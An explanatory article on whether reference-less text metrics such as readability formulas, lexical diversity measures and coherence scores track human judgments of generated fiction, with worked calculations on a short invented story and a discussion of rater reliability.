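# Do coherence, readability and lexical diversity scores track the quality of generated stories?

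## What it means for a text measure to track story quality

A reference-less metric is a number computed from a story's text, and sometimes its prompt, without comparing the story to a reference text. Average sentence length is one example. Researchers use these metrics to compare language models that write fiction, to choose between drafts, and to filter or reward text during training. In each case, they assume that readers would judge a story with a better score to be a better story.

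That assumption combines three claims. A score may detect damaged text, such as a story with its sentences shuffled. It may rank competent stories from weaker to stronger. And it may do either of these for some readers but not for others. Detecting damage is little evidence that a score can rank competent stories. A spelling checker, for example, will catch a garbled page but is no use for choosing between two published novels.

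### Why overlap with a reference fails for fiction

The older way to score generated text is to count the words it shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, a standard measure of this kind, rises as the wording gets closer to one or more references (*Text Generation*, a 2024 review). This is reasonable for translation. The source sentence determines most of what a good translation must contain, so two good translations usually share many words.

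Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, call overlap scores mostly uninformative for stories because so many different outputs are possible, and add that researchers commonly report them anyway. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*. The prompt sends a dead exterminator to an arena where he must fight every creature he ever killed. The human-written story serves as the reference, so its BLEU score is a perfect 1.00. Two machine-written stories each get 0.01, although three raters gave one of them 2, 2 and 2 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt and the other 5, 3 and 3. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, did put the two in the raters' order, at 0.24 and 0.33. An excellent story that developed the prompt differently from the reference would probably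 also get a BLEU score near 0.01.

Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, conclude that story evaluation should start from the qualities people value, such as coherence and interest, and not only from similarity to a reference. Reference-less metrics are one attempt at this. The main families are:

- Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words.
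- Lexical diversity measures capture how varied the vocabulary is.
- Coherence scores measure how closely adjacent sentences are linked (local coherence) or how similar the topics of a text's separate parts are (global coherence).
- Sentiment variance is the spread of positive and negative tone across a story's segments.
- Thematic entropy measures how evenly the segments are spread over the topics that a program finds in the text.
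- Perplexity is how unpredictable the text is, per token (a word or piece of a word), to a given language model.

Automatic text measures are inexpensive to run, and they give the same story the same score every time, which no panel of readers can guarantee. Most are also transparent, so anyone can trace a low diversity score to the repeated words that caused it. Perplexity and some coherence scores are a partial exception because they depend on which language model is used to compute them. But as Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) write in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, such metrics work at a lower level of abstraction than a reader does.

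### Four tests of validity

A score is valid to the degree that it measures what people use it to measure, which here is the quality of a story as readers judge it. Its validity depends on four tests.

1. Agreement: does the score rise and fall with readers' judgments of the same stories?
2. Indifference: does the score stay put when something irrelevant to quality changes, such as length?
3. Added information: does the score predict readers' judgments better than a simpler measure, such as a word count, already does?
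4. Transfer: does the result hold for new story generators and for other readers?

Agreement with human judges is not enough to show that a measure tracks quality, as Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. Suppose every text in an evaluation set is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would agree with human judges almost perfectly on that set, but would be almost no help in comparing two professional texts.

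Their experiments found something close to this. They tested DAE, a model trained to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source article, on the output of 16 summarization systems. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with human judgments but at 0.76 with "density", the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Density alone predicted the human judgments about as well as DAE did, so DAE did badly on both indifference and added information. It did even worse on transfer. When asked which of two systems was more faithful, DAE was right for 80% of all pairs, but for only 38% of pairs among the most advanced systems, which stayed faithful while copying little. Random guessing would be right for 50%. Dialogue metrics had similar trouble. On one dataset, a simple combination of perplexity and length beat every trained metric in the comparison.

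These results come from trained metrics scoring summaries and conversations, so the numbers do not carry over to stories. The pattern is still a good reason to require more than agreement from a measure. Durmus and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training a metric to disregard density, and it got 59% of the hard pairs right.

Length is the obvious confounder when comparing text measures with story ratings. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), a study in which experts compared machine-written stories with stories from The New Yorker, the models tended to write 20 to 50% less than the researchers asked for. The researchers had the models expand each story until it was within 200 words of its human counterpart, because evaluators are known to favor longer texts in summarization. Tutone and colleagues note that the share of different words in a text falls as the text grows, because longer texts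 repeat more words. If raters also favor longer stories, a diversity score could correlate negatively with ratings even if vocabulary made no difference to readers.

### Correlation, for stories and for systems

Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means two sets of scores move together perfectly, 0 means they have no relation of the kind the coefficient measures, and −1 means one falls whenever the other rises.

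The three common correlation coefficients are Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's. Pearson's measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two scores. Spearman's does the same after replacing the scores with ranks, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Kendall's is the share of story pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.6 means that the two scores put 80% of pairs in the same order. Kendall values tend to be smaller than the other two on the same data, so a Kendall correlation of 0.4 is not equivalent to a Pearson correlation of 0.4.

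All three coefficients can be close to zero even when a metric is informative, if the best stories sit in the middle of its range and bad ones at both ends. Tutone and colleagues expect this pattern for how much meaning varies between a story's sentences, since very low variation suggests repetition and very high variation suggests a jumble.

The result also depends on whether the correlation is computed at the level of stories or systems. For story-level correlation, Chhun and colleagues correlate the metric's scores with readers' ratings across all the stories written for one prompt, then average the correlations over prompts. For system-level correlation, they average each story generator's scores and ratings over all prompts, then correlate the averages. In the invented table below, three systems each write one story for each of three prompts. Each cell gives the metric's score, then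 the readers' rating.

| | System A | System B | System C | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40 / 2 | 30 / 3 | 90 / 4 | 0.33 |
| Prompt 2 | 30 / 1 | 60 / 2 | 50 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Prompt 3 | 50 / 3 | 60 / 4 | 40 / 5 | −0.33 |
| Average | 40 / 2 | 50 / 3 | 60 / 4 | 1.00 |

The system-level correlation is 1.00, and the story-level correlation, the average of the three prompt rows, is 0.11. Someone could rely on this metric to find the best system, but using it to choose the best of three drafts for a given prompt would be little better than picking at random. Chhun and colleagues accordingly link story-level correlation to using a metric as a training signal, and system-level correlation to comparing systems. Other researchers pool all stories into a single correlation, which partly reflects how well a metric distinguishes between systems or prompts.

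Human raters also agree more closely about systems than about individual stories. In *EvolvR* (2025), four experts rated the output of several story generators. When their scores were averaged by system, every pair of experts correlated above 0.91. On individual stories, the average correlation was between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on the criterion. Averaging cancels a lot of noise in both human and automatic scores. But a system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are systems, often ten or fewer.

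### How far readers agree

All of these coefficients use human ratings as the standard, but early evidence cast doubt on the ratings themselves. *STORIUM* (2020), which introduced a dataset and platform for collaborative storytelling, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate story passages. Their completion times showed that most had not read the preceding story.

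Karpinska and colleagues followed this up a year later with 200 human-written story fragments, each rated by three workers from 1 to 5. They ran the same task on three days, each time with new workers who met the same requirements. Agreement on coherence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13. Agreement on how likable the stories were never exceeded 0.11. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds per story. Workers who saw only stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, rated them about as highly as other workers had rated the human stories.

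English teachers did better in one respect, rating the human fragments clearly higher than GPT-2's on coherence, with averages of 4.38 and 3.73. But they also agreed poorly about individual fragments, at 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's. When two of the teachers reviewed 60 cases of strong disagreement, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about a fifth of the cases. After discussion, they reached consensus on 80%. So at least some of the disagreement came from carelessness or missing information, and some came from a real difference in strictness.

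The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a generated text more by its form than by its content. If so, a metric that measures surface form will look more valid when checked against crowd ratings than against careful readers' ratings.

Chhun and colleagues built HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 rated stories, with these problems in mind. They showed workers a human story next to the one being rated, required them to name the first character mentioned, and discarded judgments made in under 30 seconds. Three workers rated each story on six criteria. Reliability still ranged only from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, with coherence at 0.29 and engagement at 0.46. These figures are the share of variation in the three-rater averages that comes from real differences between stories, rather than from differences between raters and noise.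 The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with the number of raters, gives 0.12 for coherence with a single rater. It would take about 30 raters per story to raise that to 0.8.

Professional readers agree more, though perhaps not by as much as one would hope. In *Art or Artifice?*, ten creative-writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, with three experts per story. The tests adapt psychology's Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to fiction. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.41. It was highest (0.66) for originality of theme and layers of meaning, and lowest (0.27) for coherence and one other test. The low agreement on coherence is awkward because coherence is among the qualities that reference-less metrics are most directly designed to measure.

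The experts agreed much better on the total number of tests a story passed, with a Pearson correlation of 0.69. A good part of that agreement probably reflects how easy it was to tell the New Yorker stories from the generated ones. The New Yorker stories passed 85% of the tests, while stories by the three models, all from 2023 or earlier, passed between 9% and 30%.

Readers trained in writing agree with each other about quality more than general readers do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers chose the better written of two excerpts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.41 among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 0.08 among 516 college-educated general readers. Lay judges also put more weight on flow and ease of reading than trained judges do, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026).

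Newer studies of generated text do not consistently report higher agreement between raters. Agreement for the averaged scores of five raters was between 0.40 and 0.56 on Persian literary texts in *CLIN* (2026), and agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 across the criteria in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026). It was much higher for stories based on Persian proverbs in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), at 0.88 on whether the story fitted its proverb and 0.83 on creativity.

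Some of this spread comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose two raters each call 90% of stories coherent, entirely at random. They will still agree 82% of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance will be near zero. Something like this happened in *CuriousTogether* (2026), where raters agreed on more than 70% of yes-or-no coherence judgments but alpha was −0.018, because nearly every text got a "yes". *Narrative-UFET* (2026) had similarly lopsided scores, but used a coefficient suited to them (Gwet's AC2) and reported agreement between 0.45 and 0.89. Agreement figures from different statistics are therefore not directly comparable.

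### The ceiling on any metric

Unreliable ratings put a limit on how well any metric can do. Write the average rating of a story as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the rating an endless panel of similar readers would give and $E$ is noise unrelated to $T$. Reliability is then $R = \sigma_T^2 / \sigma_X^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A perfect metric would output $T$ itself, and its Pearson correlation with the actual ratings would be

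$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,\,T+E)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \sqrt{R}.$$

Applied to the reliabilities that Chhun and colleagues report for HANNA, this gives the following ceilings.

| Criterion | Reliability | 95% interval | Ceiling | Ceiling across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.69 | 0.42–0.81 |
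| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.54 | 0.32–0.69 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.79 |

A modest correlation should therefore be judged against the maximum possible. A correlation of 0.30 is 56% of the maximum for coherence ratings but only 40% of the maximum for complexity ratings. More raters would raise this ceiling, but studies rarely use many. Tutone and colleagues (2026), for example, averaged 2.21 ratings per story.

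The bound is rough, both because the interval for coherence is wide and because the formula is for Pearson's coefficient. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a Pearson ceiling of 0.54 corresponds to a Kendall ceiling of about 0.36, so a Kendall correlation of 0.3 with coherence would be close to the maximum.

The reliability of ratings on a criterion also depends on which stories are rated. Raters in the Persian proverb study agreed less about fluency than about other qualities because modern models rarely make grammatical errors, so the stories differed little in fluency. A ceiling computed on stories of uneven quality from 2022 may therefore be too high for a set of uniformly polished stories.

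More seriously, the formula treats agreement among raters as truth and disagreement as noise, and neither assumption is quite right. If all the raters reward length, their shared bias counts as reliable, and a word count could approach the ceiling without measuring anything a thoughtful reader cares about. And when two readers disagree because they like different things, a metric fitted to one of them could predict that reader's ratings better than the panel's ceiling suggests.

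The ceiling applies to correlations across individual stories. HANNA has 96 stories per system, and averaging over them removes most of the noise, so the ceiling for systems is close to 1. A correlation of 0.5 with coherence would be nearly the best possible for individual stories but mediocre for systems.

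## Sentence length, readability and lexical diversity: how they are computed and what they miss

The simplest reference-less metrics need only counts of sentences, words and syllables, so a patient person can work them out with a pencil. Here is a short invented story to try them on, first in a plain version:

> Anna found a key in the garden. She took the key to the shed. The key did not fit the door. Anna sat on the step and cried. Her brother came home. He saw the key and laughed. It was the key to his bike. Anna threw the key in the pond. Her brother went in after it. He came out with a frog.

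And then in an ornate one:

> Anna discovered a tarnished key in the neglected garden. With trembling fingers, she carried her treasure to the crooked old shed. Its ancient door stubbornly refused the key. Anna sank onto the mossy step and wept beneath a melancholy sky. At dusk her brother wandered home. He glimpsed the mysterious object and erupted into laughter. It merely unlocked his battered bicycle. Anna hurled the wretched thing into the silver pond. Her brother plunged into its chilly depths after it. He surfaced clutching an indignant frog.

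Both versions have ten sentences and tell the same events in the same order. The ornate version adds adjectives, longer words and some description of the weather.

### Sentence length

If a text has $S$ sentences, with $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_S$ words, the mean sentence length $m$ and its standard deviation $s$ are

$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_S}{S}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1-m)^2 + (x_2-m)^2 + \dots + (x_S-m)^2}{S}}.$$

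The plain version has 64 words in 10 sentences, so its mean sentence length is 6.4 words. The sentences have 7, 7, 7, 7, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6 and 6 words. Their squared differences from the mean add up to 8.4 and average 0.84, and the square root of that average gives a standard deviation of 0.92. The ornate version has 85 words, a mean sentence length of 8.5 words and a standard deviation of 2.16.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025), which models readers' preferences from 17 text features, includes the standard deviation of sentence length under the name "sentence rhythm". Standard deviation ignores the order of the sentences, so sentences of 4, 12, 4 and 12 words get the same value as sentences of 4, 4, 12 and 12 words, although their rhythms differ when read aloud.

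### Readability formulas

Flesch Reading Ease combines sentence length with word length:

$$\text{Flesch} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

A higher score means an easier text. The plain version has 71 syllables and scores 106.5, which is above the nominal maximum of 100. The ornate version has 135 syllables and scores 63.8. The conversion table in Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* rates the plain version as easier than fifth-grade reading and the ornate version as eighth or ninth grade. Nearly all of the drop comes from longer words, which lower the score by 40.5 points, while longer sentences lower it by 2.1.

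SMOG estimates the school grade a reader needs in order to understand a text fully. It uses the number of polysyllables, $P$, which are words of three or more syllables:

$$\text{SMOG} = 1.0430\sqrt{P \cdot \frac{30}{S}} + 3.1291.$$

The ornate version has eight polysyllables (discovered, neglected, stubbornly, melancholy, mysterious, erupted, bicycle and indignant) in ten sentences, so its score is $1.0430\sqrt{24} + 3.1291$, or about 8.2. The plain version has none, so it gets the minimum score of 3.1.

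*SMOG Grading* (McLaughlin, 1969), which introduced the formula, argues that word length and sentence length interact, so a formula should multiply them instead of adding them as Flesch's does. Counting the long words in a fixed number of sentences has the same effect as multiplying, because the count grows with both. As a result, sentence length stops mattering when there are no long words. Joining all ten plain sentences with "and" would leave the SMOG grade at 3.1.

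McLaughlin specified 30 sentences, ten each from near the beginning, middle and end of a text, after finding that smaller samples predicted difficulty far less accurately. The term $30/S$ scales a shorter text up to that size, but it also magnifies the effect of chance word choices. Changing "bike" to "bicycle" in the plain version raises its grade from 3.1 to 4.9. In a five-sentence story with no other long words, the same change would raise it to 5.7.

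The formula did well for its intended purpose. McLaughlin calibrated it on 390 passages from American school reading tests, and its predictions had a standard error of about 1.5 grades. He then had 64 university students read eight magazine and journal passages and recall what they could. The more polysyllables a passage had, the fewer of its main ideas the students recalled per minute of reading, with no exceptions among the eight passages.

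But neither he nor Flesch was trying to measure how good a text is. Flesch wanted a measure for people who write insurance booklets and consumer notices. He scored comics at 92, *Reader's Digest* at 65, *The New York Review of Books* at 35 and the *Harvard Law Review* at 32. This is a plausible ranking of difficulty, but it would be silly to judge merit by it, whether high or low scores counted as better. In public communication, lower grade levels are clearly preferred, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health gives eighth grade or lower as a common goal for general audiences. Fiction has no such goal, so anyone who uses SMOG to score stories has to decide whether a higher grade is better or worse.

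The formulas are also specific to English. McLaughlin justified counting long words by saying that in English they tend to be more precise and so take more effort to understand. In a language whose everyday words have more syllables, the same constants would make easy stories look hard.

### Lexical diversity

The type-token ratio is the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). The plain version has 38 types in 64 tokens, a ratio of 0.59. The ornate version has 66 in 85, or 0.78.

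Some of that increase comes from calling one object by several names. The plain version uses "key" six times, while the ornate version uses it twice and otherwise substitutes "treasure", "object" and "thing". This raises the ratio, but the reader has to work out that all these words refer to the same key. Avoiding repetition is also only one part of varied vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) draws on a scheme with seven dimensions, including how evenly a text uses its different words. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, adds that the words' similarity in meaning matters too.

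Distinct-n applies the same idea to sequences of $n$ words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

For single words, it is the type-token ratio. The plain version has 55 different word pairs out of 63, or 0.87, mostly because "the key" occurs five times. The ornate version repeats only "her brother", so it has 83 different pairs out of 84, or 0.99.

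Both measures fall as texts get longer. In the plain version the type-token ratio is 1.00 after the first sentence, 0.75 after the fifth and 0.59 at the end. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) are an attempt to correct this. For single words, the formula divides the number of types by the number expected if someone drew $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{\text{types}}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

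For single stories, EAD is almost the same as the type-token ratio it is meant to correct, although Tutone and colleagues describe it as independent of length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 64 random draws would produce 63.9 different words on average, so the plain version's EAD is 0.59, the same as its type-token ratio. A 1,000-word story would be expected to have 983 different words, which raises its score by less than 2%. Real stories repeat words far more than that as they get longer, because some words are much more common than others. The correction becomes substantial only when the text is large relative to the vocabulary. For 100,000 words of pooled output, for example, the expected number of different words is about 28,900. EAD may therefore be useful for comparing the pooled output of different systems, but it does little to make a short story comparable with a long one.

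MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, takes a different approach. It estimates how many words a text can run, on average, before its type-token ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72. The steps are:

1. Take the first ten words and compute their type-token ratio.
2. Add one word at a time until the ratio falls below 0.72. This completes one "factor". Start again with the next ten words.
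3. Count the unfinished stretch at the end as a fraction of a factor, $(1 - \text{ratio})/(1 - 0.72)$.
4. Divide the number of words in the text by the number of factors.
5. Do the same from the last word to the first, and average the two results.

In the plain version, 11 of the first 15 words are different, a ratio of 0.73. The sixteenth word is "key" again, which lowers the ratio to 0.69 and completes the first factor. The second factor takes 38 words and ends at the second "brother". The last ten words contain no repeats, so they add nothing to the factor count. Dividing the 64 words by two factors gives 32.0. Going backwards gives 32.2, for an average of 32.1.

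The ornate version's type-token ratio never falls below 0.72. It ends at 0.776, which counts as 0.80 of a factor, so the MTLD is 106.5. That is more words than the passage contains, because the whole value is extrapolated from a partial factor.

### How much text the diversity measures need

Extrapolation makes MTLD erratic on very short texts. The first sentence of the ornate version has no repeated words, so it has zero factors and MTLD is undefined. After two sentences MTLD is 123.5, and after three it is 73.2, because "the" and "key" have recurred. Published values can also be wrong. Marco and colleagues report some average MTLD values below zero, which is impossible because MTLD is a length.

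*Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of 20 intermediate learners of English in which text length affected MTLD less than the type-token ratio, provided the texts had at least 100 words. The paper's own analysis nevertheless went down to 30 words because some of its texts were that short. Both versions of Anna's story are under 100 words, as are many of the five-sentence stories that researchers use to test creativity.

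Bestgen compared ten diversity measures on 411 essays by learners of English, using samples of different sizes from each essay. A good measure should give an essay nearly the same score at every sample size. The type-token ratio failed badly, and so did three standard transformations of it. MTLD did much better, as did the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which averages the ratio over a sliding window of usually 50 words. HD-D, the expected type-token ratio in a random sample of usually 42 words from the text, was almost perfectly stable.

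These measures solve the length problem by reducing every text to a fixed or nearly fixed length, which someone has to choose. A story whose repetitions are further apart can be more varied than another within 50-word windows but less varied within 200-word windows. When Bestgen changed the window sizes and thresholds, the essays' relative positions shifted noticeably even for the most stable measures. A ranking by MTLD therefore depends partly on its conventional threshold of 0.72.

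Studies disagree on the best measure. *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* tested learners' speech and found the D family, which includes HD-D, unreliable across text lengths, while optimized versions of MATTR and MTLD remained reliable. Bestgen thinks many of the negative results for HD-D come from a flawed test. Researchers often cut a text into pieces and compare the pieces with the whole, but a repetition that spans two pieces exists only in the whole, so the comparison penalizes any measure that counts distant repetitions. The logic seems right to me, but Bestgen's judgment is about essays and interviews.

 

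It is best to compare stories of similar length where possible. Liimatta, in *Text length and short texts*, calls length an unavoidable confounder in this kind of research, particularly when many of the texts are short. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of about five sentences. The models' stories had more unique words but lower distinct-n scores. They were also longer, which alone would raise the number of unique words and lower distinct-n.

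### Repeated sentence patterns

A text can have varied words and still repeat the same sentence structure. To measure this, a program replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looks for repetition in the resulting sequence. Tutone and colleagues use three scores of this kind.

The part-of-speech compression ratio is the size of the tag sequence divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression programs store a repeated pattern once and then refer back to it, so a higher ratio means more repetitive sentence structure.

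The other two scores use syntactic templates, which are sequences of tags that recur in a text at least a set number of times. The template rate is the share of words that belong to at least one template. Templates-per-token is the average number of template occurrences a word belongs to, so a word in overlapping templates is counted once for each.

I sorted the words in Anna's story by hand into eight classes and counted each sequence of five consecutive classes that occurs within sentences at least twice.

 

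Four of the plain sentences share the same sequence of parts of speech: "found a key in the garden", "took the key to the shed", "was the key to his bike" and "threw the key in the pond". Together they account for 28 of the 64 words, a template rate of 0.44. The ornate version has a slightly higher rate, 0.49, because it puts an adjective before nearly every noun. A finer set of tags would produce fewer repeats, so template scores from different taggers are not comparable.

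Length also affects these scores, because a longer text gives each pattern more chances to recur and gives a compression program more earlier material to refer to. Dividing by the number of words, as in templates-per-token, does not remove this effect.

### Higher scores for the same story

The table below compares the two versions with a third text that repeats "He went back to the door." ten times. It omits the compression ratio, which is not practical to compute by hand.

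| Measure | Plain | Ornate | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 64 | 85 | 60 |
| Mean sentence length | 6.4 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 0.92 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 106.5 | 63.8 | 116.1 |
| SMOG | 3.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| EAD (vocabulary of 30,000) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| MTLD | 32.1 | 106.5 | 10.0 |
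| Template rate | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Templates-per-token | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

Every score except Flesch rises from the plain version to the ornate one, and MTLD more than triples. Flesch falls because the ornate text is harder to read. The plot doesn't change. In both versions Anna finds a key, cries on a step and throws the key into a pond. The scores change because the vocabulary is more varied and the sentences are more elaborate, whether or not they improve the story. Some readers will prefer the ornate version, but many editors would cut descriptions like the melancholy sky.

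The scores also don't measure the order of events. The mean and standard deviation of sentence length, Flesch, SMOG (computed on the whole text), the type-token ratio and EAD depend only on totals, so all 3,628,800 possible orderings of a ten-sentence story get the same scores. If the plain version is reversed, so that it opens with the frog and ends with Anna finding the key, distinct-2 and the template scores happen not to change either. Only MTLD changes, from 32.1 to 32.4, because it processes words in sequence.

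Much smaller changes can also wreck a plot without affecting the scores. Replacing "not" with "just" in the third plain sentence makes the key fit the door, so Anna's tears and the discovery that the key belongs to a bike no longer make sense, but every number in the table stays the same.

Sentence length, readability and lexical diversity scores contain essentially no information about whether causes come before effects or whether a story's ending follows from its beginning. They could still correlate with quality in a particular set of stories if the writers who plot well also tend to use more varied words, but that correlation could disappear with a different set of writers or models.

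### What the measures are good for

The diversity measures are most useful for detecting loops, as the loop column shows. A text generator that gets stuck produces text with a type-token ratio far below that of any normal story of the same length, and the ratio takes almost no computation. Readability formulas don't help detect loops, because the loop has the best Flesch score in the table.

The best diversity measure depends on the kind of repetition one wants to detect. If a generator printed the whole plain version twice in a row, the type-token ratio would halve to 0.30, but MTLD would barely move, from 32.1 to 32.2. MTLD processes the text in short segments, so it rarely compares words in the second copy with words in the first. Bestgen makes the same point about essays whose conclusion repeats the introduction, a repetition that short-segment measures miss and whole-text measures detect.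 A whole-text measure is therefore better for screening long stories for duplicated scenes.

Measuring repetition across stories requires a separate count that pools them. In the stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' work, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice each. Each of those model stories might use the phrase only once and still get a perfect distinct-5 score.

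Marco and colleagues chose their measures partly because they are easy to interpret, and present them as descriptions of a text rather than indicators of quality.

Two programs can score the same text differently if they use different counting rules. McLaughlin counts a sentence as ending only at a period, question mark or exclamation point, while Flesch also counts one as ending at a colon, semicolon or dash that closes a full unit of speech. The two rules could give quite different sentence lengths for a novelist who uses many semicolons. Lexical diversity scores likewise depend on whether "find" and "found" count as one word or two.

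## Coherence, emotional variance, theme and predictability: how they are computed and what they miss

Anna's story gets the same scores forwards and backwards on most of the word counts. The measures in this section are closer to content: who appears in a story, how similar its sentences are in meaning, how its tone changes, what subjects it covers and how predictable its words are. They need software such as a parser or a language model, so some of the examples below use small invented numbers. Most of the formulas come from Marco and colleagues, who use all of these measures except perplexity.

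### Recurring people and things

*Modeling Local Coherence* (Barzilay and Lapata, 2008) introduced the entity grid, a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing in the text. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X for any other role and a dash if it is absent. The idea is that a text is easier to follow when it stays with the same entities than when it keeps switching.

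Here is the grid for the plain version of Anna's story. Pronouns count as the person or thing they refer to, but possessives such as "her" don't count.

| Sentence | Anna | Key | Brother | Mentioned once | Link to next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna found a key in the garden. | S | O | – | garden (X) | 0.75 |
| 2. She took the key to the shed. | S | O | – | shed (X) | 0.25 |
| 3. The key did not fit the door. | – | S | – | door (O) | 0.00 |
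| 4. Anna sat on the step and cried. | S | – | – | step (X) | 0.00 |
| 5. Her brother came home. | – | – | S | | 0.75 |
| 6. He saw the key and laughed. | – | O | S | | 0.33 |
| 7. It was the key to his bike. | – | S | – | bike (X) | 0.25 |
| 8. Anna threw the key in the pond. | S | O | – | pond (X) | 0.25 |
| 9. Her brother went in after it. | – | X | S | | 0.50 |
| 10. He came out with a frog. | – | – | S | frog (X) | |

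The last column uses the formula of Marco and colleagues. For each pair of adjacent sentences, let $u$ be the number of different entities in the two sentences together, $n$ the number that occur in both, and $r$ the number that occur in both with the same role. Entity coherence is the average over all pairs:

$$C_{\text{entity}} = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{n + \tfrac{1}{2}r}{u}.$$

The first two sentences contain four entities: Anna, the key, the garden and the shed. Anna and the key appear in both and keep their roles, so the link is $(2 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. The average for the whole story is 0.34. The maximum is 1.5, not 1, and the text that repeats "He went back to the door." ten times reaches it.

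The link between the third and fourth sentences scores zero because they share no entity. But Anna cries because the key doesn't fit, which is probably the clearest causal connection in the story. The brother coming home and then seeing the key is a much looser connection, but it scores 0.75.

The score also depends on how well the software handles pronouns. A program that ignores pronouns and matches only identical nouns would give the same story 0.16, less than half as much.

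Barzilay and Lapata counted transitions, the ways an entity's role changes from one sentence to the next, instead of using a fixed formula like this one. Anna's grid has ten entities and nine steps, so it has 90 transitions. In five of them an entity goes from subject to absent, so that transition has a probability of 0.06. Barzilay and Lapata then trained a program on pairs of better and worse texts to learn which transitions are typical of the better ones. The original method therefore doesn't assume that more repetition is better, but what it learns depends on the genre of the training texts. When trained on aviation accident reports, it picked the original over a shuffled copy 90% of the time for other accident reports. When trained on news stories about earthquakes, it did so only 67% of the time for the accident reports.

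### Similarity between adjacent sentences

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a sentence, produced by a model that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the $S$ sentences of a story have the embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_S$, embedding coherence is the average similarity of each one to the next:

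$$C_{\text{local}} = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{e}_1, \mathbf{e}_2) + \cos(\mathbf{e}_2, \mathbf{e}_3) + \dots + \cos(\mathbf{e}_{S-1}, \mathbf{e}_S)}{S-1}.$$

Suppose three sentences have the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine similarities between adjacent sentences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the coherence is their average, 0.7. Swapping the last two sentences changes the similarities to 0 and 0.6, so the coherence falls to 0.3. Coherence has an advantage over the type-token ratio because it is sensitive to order. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so reversing the original order would still give 0.7. A story that repeated a single sentence throughout would get the maximum score of 1.

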